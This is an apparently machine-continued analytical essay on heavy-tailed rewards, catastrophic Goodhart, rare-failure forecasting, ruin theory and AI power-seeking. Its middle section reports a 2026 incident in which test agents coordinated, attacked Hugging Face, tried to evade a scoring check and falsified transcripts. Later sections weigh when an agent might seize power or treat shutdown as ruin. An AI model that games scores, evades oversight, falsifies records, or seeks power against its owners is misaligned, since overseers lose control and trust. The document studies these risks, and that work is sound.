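The penalty works poorly when the reward has a heavy tail. Suppose that the base model's outputs earn a reward above r with probability r⁻², for any r above 1, so that the average reward is 2. Rewards between 1 million and 1.1 million then have a base probability of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹³. Now train the model to produce such outputs with probability 0.001, and leave its behaviour otherwise unchanged. The expected reward rises by about 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000. The cost is

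0.001 × ln(0.001 / (1.7 × 10⁻¹³)) + 0.999 × ln 0.999 ≈ 0.02 nats,

the same as for the slightly biased coin. The logarithm is what keeps the cost low. These outputs have become billions of times more common, but the logarithm of that ratio is only about 22, and the formula multiplies it by 0.001.

The same gain requires less KL divergence further out in the tail. Moving a probability of one in a million to rewards just above a billion also raises the expected reward by about 1,000, but adds only 0.00003 nats of divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high expected reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. They extended the proof to language models, which build an output one piece at a time and receive a reward for the finished text.

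In the example, 999 of every 1,000 outputs come from the base model's usual behaviour, so a developer who samples 100 outputs has a 90% chance of seeing nothing unusual. If the enormous rewards on the remaining one are errors, the trained model is on average no more useful than before, even though its expected reward is hundreds of times higher. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

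An exponential tail prevents this. Let the chance of a reward above r be e⁻ʳ. Rewards near a million then have a base probability of about e to the power −1,000,000, and moving a probability of 0.001 to them costs

0.001 × (1,000,000 + ln 0.001) ≈ 1,000 nats.

Each unit of expected reward gained this way requires about one nat. The most efficient way to raise the average is to reweight every output's probability in proportion to an exponential function of its reward. With the 0.02 nats that produced a gain of 1,000 under the heavy tail, this method raises the average reward from 1 to only about 1.2. Kwa and colleagues also showed that if error and true value are both light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty can make the expected true value arbitrarily large.

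The theorem about heavy tails proves that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both grow, in which case the true value might grow too. They are more worried about developers who hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. Once the expected reward is large, an agent with a fixed KL divergence gains more by making its rare errors more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers, so quality may fall back towards the base model's.

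A bounded reward removes the danger, because no single output can then outweigh the rest. Developers of agents that play Atari video games limit each change in score to between −1 and 1. But capping rewards can cause a different error when the goal itself is heavy-tailed, as financial returns are. A trading agent with capped rewards could receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

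### What the measurements found

Whether these theorems matter in practice depends on how heavy the tails of real reward distributions are. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random text, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, for the Pythia model on random text and for Starling on Llama's texts. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards for random text were light-tailed, but random text is an unrealistic starting point for training.

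Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so the researchers also used a search algorithm to find text with an unusually high reward. The best text it found was so improbable under Llama that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence from Llama of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, a developer could raise the reward far more by keeping only the best one in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary outputs. The search therefore found nothing like the worked example, where enormous rewards require little divergence.

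This is reassuring only for small reward models of that period. The search covered a tiny fraction of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed. Light-tailed errors aren't enough for safety either, because the favourable theorems also assume that errors are independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues show that if a reward model scores excellent answers exactly but misjudges mediocre ones, the highest scores can go almost entirely to mediocre answers, even when the errors are normally distributed.

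Something like this may already happen. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that training too hard against a reward model lowered true quality, which should not happen if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are dependent. They also consider it possible that the reward models in those experiments had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search would find heavy tails in open reward models.

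### When proxy and goal rise together

The theorem also holds with error and true value swapped. If the true value has the heavier tail, optimizing the proxy hard works very well, because an extreme proxy score almost always means an extreme true value, and the expected error returns to its average.

This can happen when proxy and goal share a strong cause. For example, a relief agency might send help to the towns with the most emergency calls after heavy rain. Calls and damage both depend on the severity of the local flood, plus separate unrelated factors. Suppose the chance of a severity above r is r⁻², and the unrelated factors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Among 10,000 towns, the worst flood has a severity of around 100, while the largest unrelated factor is typically below 4, so the town with the most calls will nearly always be the town with the most damage. If severity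 were normal too, the chance that the same town had both the most calls and the most damage would fall towards zero as the number of towns grew.

There is some evidence that different traits in language models have shared causes. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it also began to give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. If harmful traits come together like this, training a model to be helpful might also make it more honest and more willing to accept correction. But a shared cause can also spread harm, as it did here from a narrow task to many others. The experiment doesn't show whether good traits would stay together under much stronger optimization.

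A shared cause gives less protection against an agent that can act on the proxy directly. The relief agency can safely rank towns by calls as long as residents phone only because they need help. If a town learns how the agency decides, its residents can make a thousand calls on a dry day. Flooding doesn't cause those calls, so its heavy tail no longer protects the ranking. The protection therefore depends largely on whether an agent can only select among outputs or can also interfere with how its work is scored.

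### The Hugging Face incident

Agents increasingly do long tasks on their own, and their supervisors often see little except a score. The score may overstate the quality of the work even when nobody cheats. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. The objector in the 2022 argument worried about something worse, that delegated agents would pursue a proxy for some time before anyone noticed, and this happened on a large scale at OpenAI in July 2026.

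OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone, on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit known flaws in software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model and, to a lesser extent, to GPT-5.6 Sol.

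Many of the agents that began looking for a way to cheat had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit could not be exploited. The test's developers had not intended this. A passing score is reasonable evidence of a working exploit when the task is solvable, but an agent can pass an impossible task only through an error or by cheating, so the proxy no longer has any connection with the goal. This is a change of regime in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, and the agents responded by trying to manipulate the score.

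*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had a general way to cheat within four hours. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating, so they spent the following days trying to get around this check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check, and the first method would have worked. Much of the damage therefore came from the agents trying to evade a check that they had wrongly guessed was part of the grading.

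Early accounts described the attack as a search for answers, with Fortune (2026) reporting in July that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for material that would let them pass. METR later investigated and concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In both accounts, the aim was to pass the test, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

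Some of METR's findings don't fit the simple picture of each agent maximizing its own score. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the others. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, which the recipients often divided and passed on. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with that agent. Many agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside the scope of their tasks, so better knowledge of the rules would probably not have stopped them.

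The agents began organizing through messages on the evening of 8 July, and the attack began on 11 July. According to OpenAI's report, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI learned of its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked.

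Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. The agents also tried to make their records less reliable, and METR found that they had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, so the report does not establish how the agents became so persistent. OpenAI also chose the period under review and could remove confidential material from the report, although METR says the text notes any removal that was important to the conclusions.

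The incident supports the objection about delegation more than the one about calibration. The agents faced an unusual condition, an impossible task that they could pass only by cheating, and the people in charge had not prepared for how thousands of agents would respond. The agents' failure did not come from underestimating a rare danger.

### Forecasting failures that tests have not found

Ordinary tests are too small for a developer to estimate the risk of rare failures beforehand. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 3 million failures in a billion uses.

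*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test by measuring a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a dangerous request every time a tester tries it and still have a one in 10,000 chance of complying. These probabilities vary between queries, and the pattern among the highest indicates how high they would go in a larger set of queries.

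If p is a query's elicitation probability, its score is

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The method assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls linearly as ψ rises. It fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. If the line puts the worst query in 100 at a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 at 10⁻⁴, the exponent halves with each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is then 10⁻² for the worst in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000, so a behaviour that looks negligible in the test becomes likely to appear in use.

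The researchers tested this on Claude models with requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all settings, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

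They also tested whether a model would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. Forecasts of the highest probability of a power-seeking answer were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 on questions where no instruction in the test had pushed that probability above one half, and those are the questions where a developer most needs a forecast.

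The largest extrapolation in these experiments was a factor of 1,000, but a popular model answers billions of queries. The method also assumes that the queries in use come from the same source as those in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how much can go wrong even when this assumption holds. The ten highest scores depend partly on luck, which usually makes the forecast somewhat too high. If the tail of the scores is heavier than exponential, the forecast tends to be too low. It can be much too low if the queries in use include a rare kind that the test missed, because the line then describes only the common kinds.

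Schwarzer and Niekum found such underestimates with real users' queries. Using prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tried.

A better forecasting formula can't help if the common queries contain little information about the rare ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum trained the model itself to make the forecast accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test and a large simulated deployment, forecast the deployment from the test, and adjusted the model to reduce the error. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were strong attacks, so a test of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none. On passwords not used in training, the method cut the squared forecast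 error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only lowered the risk. In a simulated maze with rare traps, the method cut the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary reward training, but a statistical correction applied afterwards helped the new method more.

This training is open to Goodhart's law, since a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In a version without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method prevents this by passing on only corrections that would lower a query's risk. The researchers also checked whether their models had merely learned to leak the password later in the reply, which the training measure would have missed. In 8,064 sampled replies from each version of a larger model, the original leaked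 the password in 388 and the trained version in none. But their models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the tests used new examples of the same kinds of danger used in training.

Importance sampling instead makes the failures more common and then corrects for the change, much as Lancelin and colleagues did with heat waves. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards harmful answers, samples from the steered version, and weights each answer by how much less likely it was under the original model. This estimates the chance of harm for a given query with far fewer samples, and could supply the probabilities that Jones and colleagues need. But steering reveals only the kinds of harm it is designed to produce, and deliberately producing severe failures may itself be dangerous.

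The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of failure without finding examples, since a red team may miss them, especially if an AI system behaves well whenever it suspects a test. The method would describe a range of possible inputs as a probability distribution and calculate how that distribution changes through each layer of the network. If a catastrophe required 20 internal features to be strong at once, and each was strong 1% of the time, its probability would be 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, assuming the features were independent. But it could be as high as 1% if a single cause switched on all 20, so the estimate depends on correctly analyzing what the features have in common. In the paper's experiments, the center's methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling.

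Dependence between agents causes a similar problem. Jones and colleagues treat each answer as a separate draw when they calculate overall risk, which is reasonable for a chatbot with unconnected users. But suppose one agent in 10,000 would set up a channel for cheating, and 5% of the others would join once it existed. A developer who tests 1,000 agents one at a time has only a 10% chance of seeing any misbehaviour. Even a developer who knew the exact rate would, assuming independence, expect two bad agents among 20,000. If all 20,000 run together, there is an 86% chance that at least one sets up the channel, in which case about 1,000 take part.

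## How far wealth and power protect an insurer and a buyer of solar panels

An owner who cannot forecast an agent's rare failures might still make sure that the agent has enough wealth to survive them. One participant in the 2022 argument replied that the easiest protection against rare events is to become wealthy so quickly that they no longer matter. Insurance is a good test of this idea because insurers hold capital to survive rare losses. Ruin theory, the study of how likely a given amount of capital is to run out, goes back to Filip Lundberg's work in 1903.

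### The fire insurer's expected profit

*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a LessWrong post, describes a hypothetical fire insurer with a monthly revenue of $2.5 million. Its claims are low in most months, but they reach around $5 million about once a year and around $25 million about once a decade. In general, claims of around N million dollars occur once every N^1.5 months. The post concludes that, ignoring bankruptcy laws and other practical limits, the insurer's expected profit in a random month is minus infinity.

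Whether the mean is infinite depends on what "around N million" means. The post treats N^−1.5 as a probability density. If the smallest monthly total is $1 million, the chance of claims above $x million is x^−0.5, and the mean is infinite. But such an insurer would pay more than $4 million in half of all months and more than $25 million in one month out of five, which hardly fits the description of a company whose claims are usually low.

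The figures make more sense as chances of exceeding a given size:

P(X > x) = x^−1.5 for x ≥ 1.

The mean of a positive quantity is the area under this curve, so

mean = 1 + ∫₁^∞ x^−1.5 dx = 1 + 2 = 3.

The expected cost is $3 million a month, so the insurer loses an average of $0.5 million a month. It will still go broke in the end because its price is too low, but it could raise the price. If the expected cost were infinite, no price would be high enough.

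The post then supposes that the insurer investigates every big fire and prevents that kind from recurring, until the $5 million and $25 million claims almost disappear. It concludes that expected profit is still minus infinity, so fixing problems as they come up is useless against a long tail. With a finite mean, preventing every claim up to $25 million would cut the expected cost from $3 million to $0.6 million a month and turn the average loss into a $1.9 million profit. But the remaining cost would all fall in 0.8% of months, and the insurer might wait a decade for the first of them.

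The insurer loses money even if its losses have a ceiling. Several readers had objected that such a ceiling exists. One set it at $10 billion, the cost if every insured building burned down, and concluded that the company was profitable. That ceiling makes the mean loss finite whether the frequencies are chances of exceeding a size or densities. In the first case, it lowers the mean only from $3 million to $2.98 million. In the second, the mean is about $199 million a month.

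Real losses can have tails about this heavy. According to a talk published by the National Academies Press, dollar losses from natural disasters follow a power law, with the worst events orders of magnitude above the typical one. According to the blog post *Infinite moments*, a second-hand source, studies of Danish fire insurance claims found an infinite variance, and a study of damage from US tropical cyclones found a finite mean and an infinite variance. An exponent of 1.5 also gives a finite mean and an infinite variance.

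### What more capital buys

Suppose that the insurer corrects its price. It receives one claim a month on average, at random times, with a mean of $3 million, and it charges $3.6 million a month, 20% more than the expected claims. In the standard model, with starting capital u and premiums of c a month,

capital at time t = u + c × t − all claims up to t,

and ruin means that this ever falls below zero. Let λ be the number of claims a month and μ the mean claim. If c is no larger than λμ, ruin is certain, however much capital the insurer starts with. The exact chance of ruin is simple when claims have an exponential distribution, which is light-tailed:

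chance of ruin = (λμ/c) × e^(−Ru), where R = (c − λμ)/(cμ).

Here R is 1/18 per million dollars. An insurer with $100 million in capital has a 0.32% chance of ruin, and one with $200 million has a 0.0012% chance. Doubling the capital roughly squares the chance of ruin because the insurer must lose $100 million and then another $100 million.

For heavy-tailed claims such as the fire insurer's, ruin theory gives an approximation that becomes exact as capital grows:

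chance of ruin ≈ λμ/(c − λμ) × (1/μ) × ∫ᵤ^∞ P(X > y) dy.

The first factor is 3/0.6, or 5. With the power law above, the rest is (2/3)/√u, with u in millions, so the chance is about 3.33/√u.

| Starting capital | Exponential claims | Power-law claims (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.32% | 33% |
| $200 million | 0.0012% | 24% |
| $10 billion | practically zero | 3.3% |

The approximation somewhat overstates the risk at $100 million, but capital clearly protects the insurer with power-law claims less than it protects the other, even though both have the same mean claim and premiums. Multiplying its capital by 100 cuts its chance of ruin only about tenfold, and it would need about $1 trillion to be as safe as the other is with $100 million. A single claim can exceed everything it owns, so it can fail without a long run of bad luck.

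The 20% margin also assumes that the insurer knows its expected claims, but with a heavy tail its own records are likely to mislead it. There is a 38% chance that none of 120 claims, which take ten years to arrive, exceeds $25 million. The average claim in such a record is about $2.4 million. An insurer that adds 20% to this will charge $2.9 million a month for a risk that costs $3 million. Its capital can cover a run of bad luck, but if miscalibration keeps its price too low, it will eventually run out of money however much it starts with.

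Uncertainty about the rate of claims can raise an insurer's chance of ruin even when its estimate is right on average. *Modified ruin probability for a Cramér-Lundberg model* (2026) covers an insurer that does not know this rate. When claims are heavy-tailed, the first factor in the formula becomes an average over the possible rates. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.85 or 1.15 claims a month. The factor is 2.4 at the lower rate and 23 at the higher one, where premiums barely exceed expected claims. The average is 12.7, compared with 5 when the rate is known to be 1, so the chance of ruin with $10 billion rises from 3.3% to 8.5%, although the expected number of claims is the same. If the rate could be as high as 1.2, premiums would no longer exceed expected claims at that rate, and the chance of ruin could never fall below the chance that the rate was that high, however much money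 the insurer held.

### Moderate losses that arrive together

A heavy tail can also arise when no single loss is large. In *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model*, Klinge and Schmeck (2026) let the insurer's clock sometimes jump forward, so that all the claims from the skipped period arrive at once, as when hail damages thousands of cars. The clock keeps normal time on average, so the jumps change only the timing of claims, not the expected claims or the fair premium.

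In Klinge and Schmeck's main example, individual claims are exponential. About nine-tenths of them arrive one by one, and the rest come in bundles whose sizes follow a power law. With an exponent of 1.5 for the bundles and the premiums used above, their formula gives an insurer with $10 billion of capital about a 0.1% chance of ruin. Without the bundles, the chance would be practically zero. Each further doubling of capital reduces the chance by only about 30%. Klinge and Schmeck also prove that when both the claims and the bundle sizes are light-tailed, the chance of ruin still falls exponentially with capital, but never faster than it would without bundles and usually more slowly.

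An agent that has only seen each kind of loss separately may badly underestimate how much money it needs if they happen together. Waymo's remote workers faced a similar problem in San Francisco, when hundreds of routine requests from cars arrived at once.

A contract can do more than a fortune against losses like these. Suppose the insurer with power-law claims pays at most $25 million on any one of them. Its mean claim falls to $2.6 million, and with the same 20% margin it charges $3.12 million a month. Because its claims now have an upper limit, it can use Lundberg's inequality, which *Singular Problems for Integro-Differential Equations in Dynamic Insurance Models* (2015) states in this form:

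chance of ruin ≤ e^(−Ru), where R solves ∫₀^∞ P(X > x) × e^(Rx) dx = c/λ.

Here R is about 0.047 per million dollars. The chance of ruin is at most 0.9% with $100 million and 0.008% with $200 million, compared with about 33% and 24% without the limit. The customers now bear the losses above the limit. The limit applies to each claim separately, so it gives less protection when many buildings burn on the same night.

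### Losses that grow with wealth

In all these examples, the size of a claim does not depend on the insurer's wealth, but many losses do grow with wealth. A fund that buys $10 of shares for every $1 of its own money loses everything when the shares fall by 10%, whether it owns a thousand dollars or a billion. Without borrowing, wealth gives a little protection. An agent that loses half its money in every crash can survive six or seven more crashes if it starts 100 times richer.

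Insurers face a version of this problem because they invest their reserves. *Ruin probability in the presence of risky investments* (2010) examines an insurer that keeps all its capital in an asset with a mean return of a and a volatility of σ. If σ² is less than 2a, the chance of ruin falls only as a power of the starting capital:

chance of ruin is proportional to u^(−β), where β = 2a/σ² − 1.

With a mean return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, β is 3, so doubling the capital cuts the chance of ruin to about an eighth. At a volatility of 30%, β is 0.78, and doubling the capital cuts the chance by only about 42%. At 40%, β is zero, and *A proof of a conjecture in the Cramér-Lundberg model with investments* (2010) shows that ruin is certain for every starting capital.

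An asset with a positive average return can still ruin its owner because gains and losses multiply. If an investment rises by 50% in half of all years and falls by 40% in the other half, its average return is 5% a year, but one good year and one bad year turn $100 into $90. A few very lucky histories raise the average, while in a typical history the money shrinks. Typical growth stops when the variance of returns, σ², reaches twice the average return, a.

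An insurer can avoid certain ruin by investing less of its reserve in the risky asset. Kabanov and Pergamenshchikov (2015), in *In the Life Insurance Business Risky Investments are Dangerous*, found the same division between a power law and certain ruin for companies that pay annuities, and used it to work out how much of the reserve a company can safely invest. If the rest earns nothing, the share in the risky asset must stay below 2a/σ². With an 8% return (a) and 60% volatility (σ), the limit is 44%. A company that exceeds this limit will fail even if it starts out very rich.

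Some losses ruin an agent no matter how much it owns. In the discussion of *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, someone asked how trading programs cope with rare errors, and the reply described Knight Capital, then the largest high-frequency trader in US shares. On 1 August 2012 the firm accidentally connected a program that generated random test orders to the real market. Fixing the problem took about 45 minutes, and by then the firm was ruined. A bigger trader can survive a bigger loss, but the same error also makes it place bigger orders.

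Money can help against such losses only by making them less likely. A rich driver can buy a safer car, but her money is no use to her after a fatal crash. To spend money this way, an agent has to know which danger to guard against, so it needs some of the knowledge that wealth was supposed to replace.

### When speed shortens exposure

Ruin theory also shows how much danger an agent faces while it is still getting rich. Take the insurer with power-law claims and $100 million again. Its capital grows by $0.6 million a month on average, so after t months the chance that the next month's claim ruins it is roughly (100 + 0.6t)^−1.5. Adding up these chances gives

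chance of ruin within t months ≈ 3.33 × (1/√100 − 1/√(100 + 0.6t)).

The insurer's chance of ruin is about 8% over ten years and 22% over a century, compared with 33% if it operates forever. An owner who sells the business after ten years therefore avoids most of the risk. *On subexponential tails for the maxima of negatively driven compound renewal* (2016) proves an approximation for the chance of ruin within a limited time that holds uniformly for periods of every length.

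Suppose instead that the owner wants to reach $1 billion. At $0.6 million a month this takes 1,500 months, or 125 years, and the formula gives a 23% chance of ruin on the way. If the insurer sells ten times as many policies, it can get there in 12.5 years, but it still has to face about 1,500 claims, so its chance of ruin is still 23%.

Getting rich quickly helps against dangers that arise regardless of what the agent does, because it shortens the time the agent is exposed to them before it is rich. If a war with an annual chance of 1% would destroy the insurer's business, getting rich quickly cuts the chance that the war comes first from 72% to 12%. Speed does not help when the danger comes from the activity that makes the agent rich. An agent can also look rich because it has ignored a rare event that has not happened yet.

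The protection also has to last after the agent reaches its target. An insurer that has $1 billion and keeps selling the same policies still has about a 10% chance of ruin.

### Panels for a green sun or a blue one

So far we have treated wealth as a single number, but the usefulness of a possession can depend on what happens. The researcher Jessica Taylor illustrated this in a 2016 post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*. The convergent instrumental subgoals it describes, such as gaining money, are forms of empowerment.

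In Taylor's example, everyone knows the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, but nobody knows which. People disagree about the odds, and no evidence will settle the matter. Some solar panels absorb only green light and others only blue. If 60% of the panels people buy absorb green light, an AI unsure of its user's beliefs can spend 60% of the user's panel budget on those and the rest on panels that absorb blue.

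Suppose the world spends $100 million on panels, including $1 million from the user. With the 60:40 split, the user produces 1% of the world's energy under either sun. Spending everything on green panels would give the user about 1.7% if the sun turned green and nothing if it turned blue. The split gives up the chance of a larger share but guarantees that the user's share won't fall.

The AI did not need an opinion about the sun. Taylor argues that an agent can sometimes do without good probabilities for facts that are hard to check if it can estimate the probabilities its rivals are acting on. She extends this to questions of timing and place, such as how far ahead to plan. This seems to let an agent with a thin training distribution avoid the need for calibration altogether.

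But the method works only if the agent can list the possible outcomes before buying. If the sun turns red, the split between green and blue panels is worthless. Nobody could have listed many of the rare events that worried the objector in 2022.

The agent must also be able to buy a position in each outcome, in any proportion. Panels come in small units, but a government is either at war or not, and a firm that builds a factory on a flood plain risks the whole factory in a flood. Finally, the agent has to see what its rivals are doing. Panel sales are easy to count, but investors and generals often hide their positions, and some would mislead an agent if they knew it was copying them.

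Even when all of this holds, the method protects only the agent's relative power. Suppose that 99% of the world's panels are green and the sun turns blue. The user still produces 1% of the world's energy, but the world now produces about a hundredth of what it would have produced under a green sun. If the user needs a fixed amount of energy to keep warm, the same share may not provide enough. An agent that copies the market also copies its miscalibration, so when everyone has neglected the same rare event, the agent suffers along with everyone else.

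Copying rivals also works less well when the contest is not zero-sum. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* lists objections to the broader idea that an agent can keep up with its rivals by imitating how they gain influence. One is that some goals are easier to gather influence for than others, since it is easier for developers to build AIs that pursue goals whose success can be readily checked. Another is that somebody can threaten to destroy things of value, and an agent that cares about those things cannot protect them just by owning its usual share.

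### Gaining influence now and deciding later

Empowerment may also offer a way around the horizon problem. An agent might have learned to act well over 100 days but now have to plan for 10,000, or about 27 years. One suggestion is for it to spend today acquiring money and other flexible influence, and tomorrow follow the best plan it knows for the remaining 99 days. By repeating this, it could pursue very distant aims without learning to predict the distant future. It would only need to know that money and influence will be useful later.

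People use this strategy too. A student who doesn't know what work she will want at 40 can still learn English and save money. The strategy works if what the agent collects keeps its value until the agent needs it, and judging whether it will is itself a long-horizon problem.

An event with an annual chance of 1% has about a 0.3% chance of happening within 100 days and a 24% chance within 10,000. If the agent earns a steady income by insuring other people against that event, the income will look almost risk-free over 100 days, and a measure of influence based on such periods will include the premiums but hardly reflect the disaster. The agent could then get rich in a way that exposes it to the very event it was saving for. Ordinary savings don't create that exposure, but inflation, a bank failure or confiscation can still wipe them out, and a record of 100-day periods will contain few examples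 of these.

### When power is a useful aim

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines the separate question of whether agents with unknown goals would want power at all. He treats power as the range of results that an agent can bring about. An agent's options are its available strategies, each of which leads to certain outcomes with certain probabilities. He imagines an agent that maximizes expected utility and has goals drawn at random by a process that favours no outcome over another. A position is a convergent goal if such an agent is more likely than not to choose it over the alternative.

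The answer depends on how one position's options compare with another's.

| The more powerful position's options | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Include all the other's options and some new ones | More likely than not chooses it |
| Go beyond the other's options in every direction | Almost certainly chooses it |
| Include the other's options and more, once some outcomes trade places | Is at least as likely to choose it as the other |
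| Go beyond the other's options in every direction, once some outcomes trade places | More likely than not chooses it |

A visa for Spain and Portugal is more powerful than a visa for Spain alone in the sense of the first row. Nobody has a reason to prefer the narrower visa, although a traveller who only wants to see Madrid has no reason to prefer the broader one either. Money comes close to being power in the sense of the second row, because it can raise the chance of success at almost anything. Survival and information usually increase power as well. I. J. Good, the statistician of the Good–Turing estimate, proved that free information never has a negative value, since an agent can always ignore it.

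Most real choices close off some options and open others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of them in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, again leaving the other nine equally likely.

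An agent that is content with anything except one disaster should take the first position, which rules the disaster out, while the second leaves about an 8% chance of it. An agent that cares only about a single prize should take the second position, which gives it a 25% chance of the prize instead of 11%. The first position resembles an insurance policy and the second a lottery ticket, and which gives more power depends on what the agent wants. An agent that seeks power in order to survive rare events is like the first agent, and it may turn down riches that come with a larger chance of ruin.

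These exceptions matter less when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is attractive under almost any goal, so an agent may accept serious risks to obtain it. If an agent rates its present prospects at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the position of power at 0.9, and a failed attempt at 0, it should make the attempt when the chance of failure is below one in three. Such opportunities are rarer in a world with many strong rivals, and Tarsney expects the theory to give little guidance about what agents will do there.

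### Whether poor calibration is a reason to seek power

The first commenter in the 2022 thread expected rare events to push an agent towards wealth and power, and ruin theory suggests how strong that push could be. Suppose an insurer wants its chance of ruin to be at most 0.32%. If it is sure that claims are exponential, $100 million is enough. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that they follow the power law instead, it needs about $10.7 billion, more than 100 times as much.

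This increase comes from the agent recognizing how little it knows. An agent that wrongly believes that tails are light will feel safe with very little, so it has less reason to gather resources. Teaching an agent that it knows little about extreme events may therefore make it both more cautious and more inclined to gather resources, which is uncomfortable for a developer who worries about AI systems taking power from people.

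Overconfidence is also dangerous when seizing power is risky. The agent in the last example should refuse if the true chance of failure is 50%, but it will go ahead if it estimates that chance at 10% because its training data contain few failed attempts. The effect of misjudging risks depends on which ones the agent gets wrong. Exaggerating the dangers of its present position and underestimating those of a takeover both make it more likely to attempt one.

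These examples show that an agent can have a motive to seek power, but not that this motive would usually be decisive. The insurer wanted so much capital because it had a fixed safety target. An agent that weighed the cost of extra capital would stop much earlier, because when losses have a heavy tail, each additional dollar adds less safety. It would also consider other remedies, such as the $25 million limit on claims, which made the insurer far safer without any extra capital. An agent can also buy insurance, avoid commitments that could ruin it, gather information, or ask its owner for help. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones, and training might make these systems averse to seizing power.

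Whether these remedies are enough depends on the loss the agent fears. If it manages a company's money and fears a recession, its owners can limit its positions and agree to cover losses above a certain size, which removes much of the reason to hoard. But an agent that wants above all to keep running might count being switched off as ruin, and its owners could not insure it against that without giving up some control over it.

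## Long-Term Capital Management and wealth gained before a crash

An agent that ignores a rare event can grow rich until the event happens, and until then its wealth looks like evidence of good judgement. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund, may be an example. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds for institutions and rich people. LTCM earned about 40% a year in 1995 and 1996, then lost more than 90% of its capital in 1998. People ran the fund, but they estimated its risks from past prices, as a trading model does.

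### How the fund made money

The bond trader John Meriwether founded LTCM with the finance theorists Robert C. Merton and Myron Scholes and former colleagues from the investment bank Salomon Brothers. LTCM began trading in February 1994. MacKenzie's chapter *Arbitrage*, which draws on interviews with traders, describes its main strategy as betting that gaps between the prices of similar assets would close.

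For example, Royal Dutch and Shell divided the income of one oil group in a fixed 60:40 ratio, yet in 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8% more than that ratio implied. LTCM bought Shell shares and sold borrowed Royal Dutch shares. It would profit if the gap closed, whatever happened to the oil price or the stock market.

Such gaps were small, so LTCM borrowed heavily to exploit them. In one trade, it took a $5 billion position with only $100–125 million of its own money. It made $35 million, which was 0.7% of the position but about 30% of the money it had put in.

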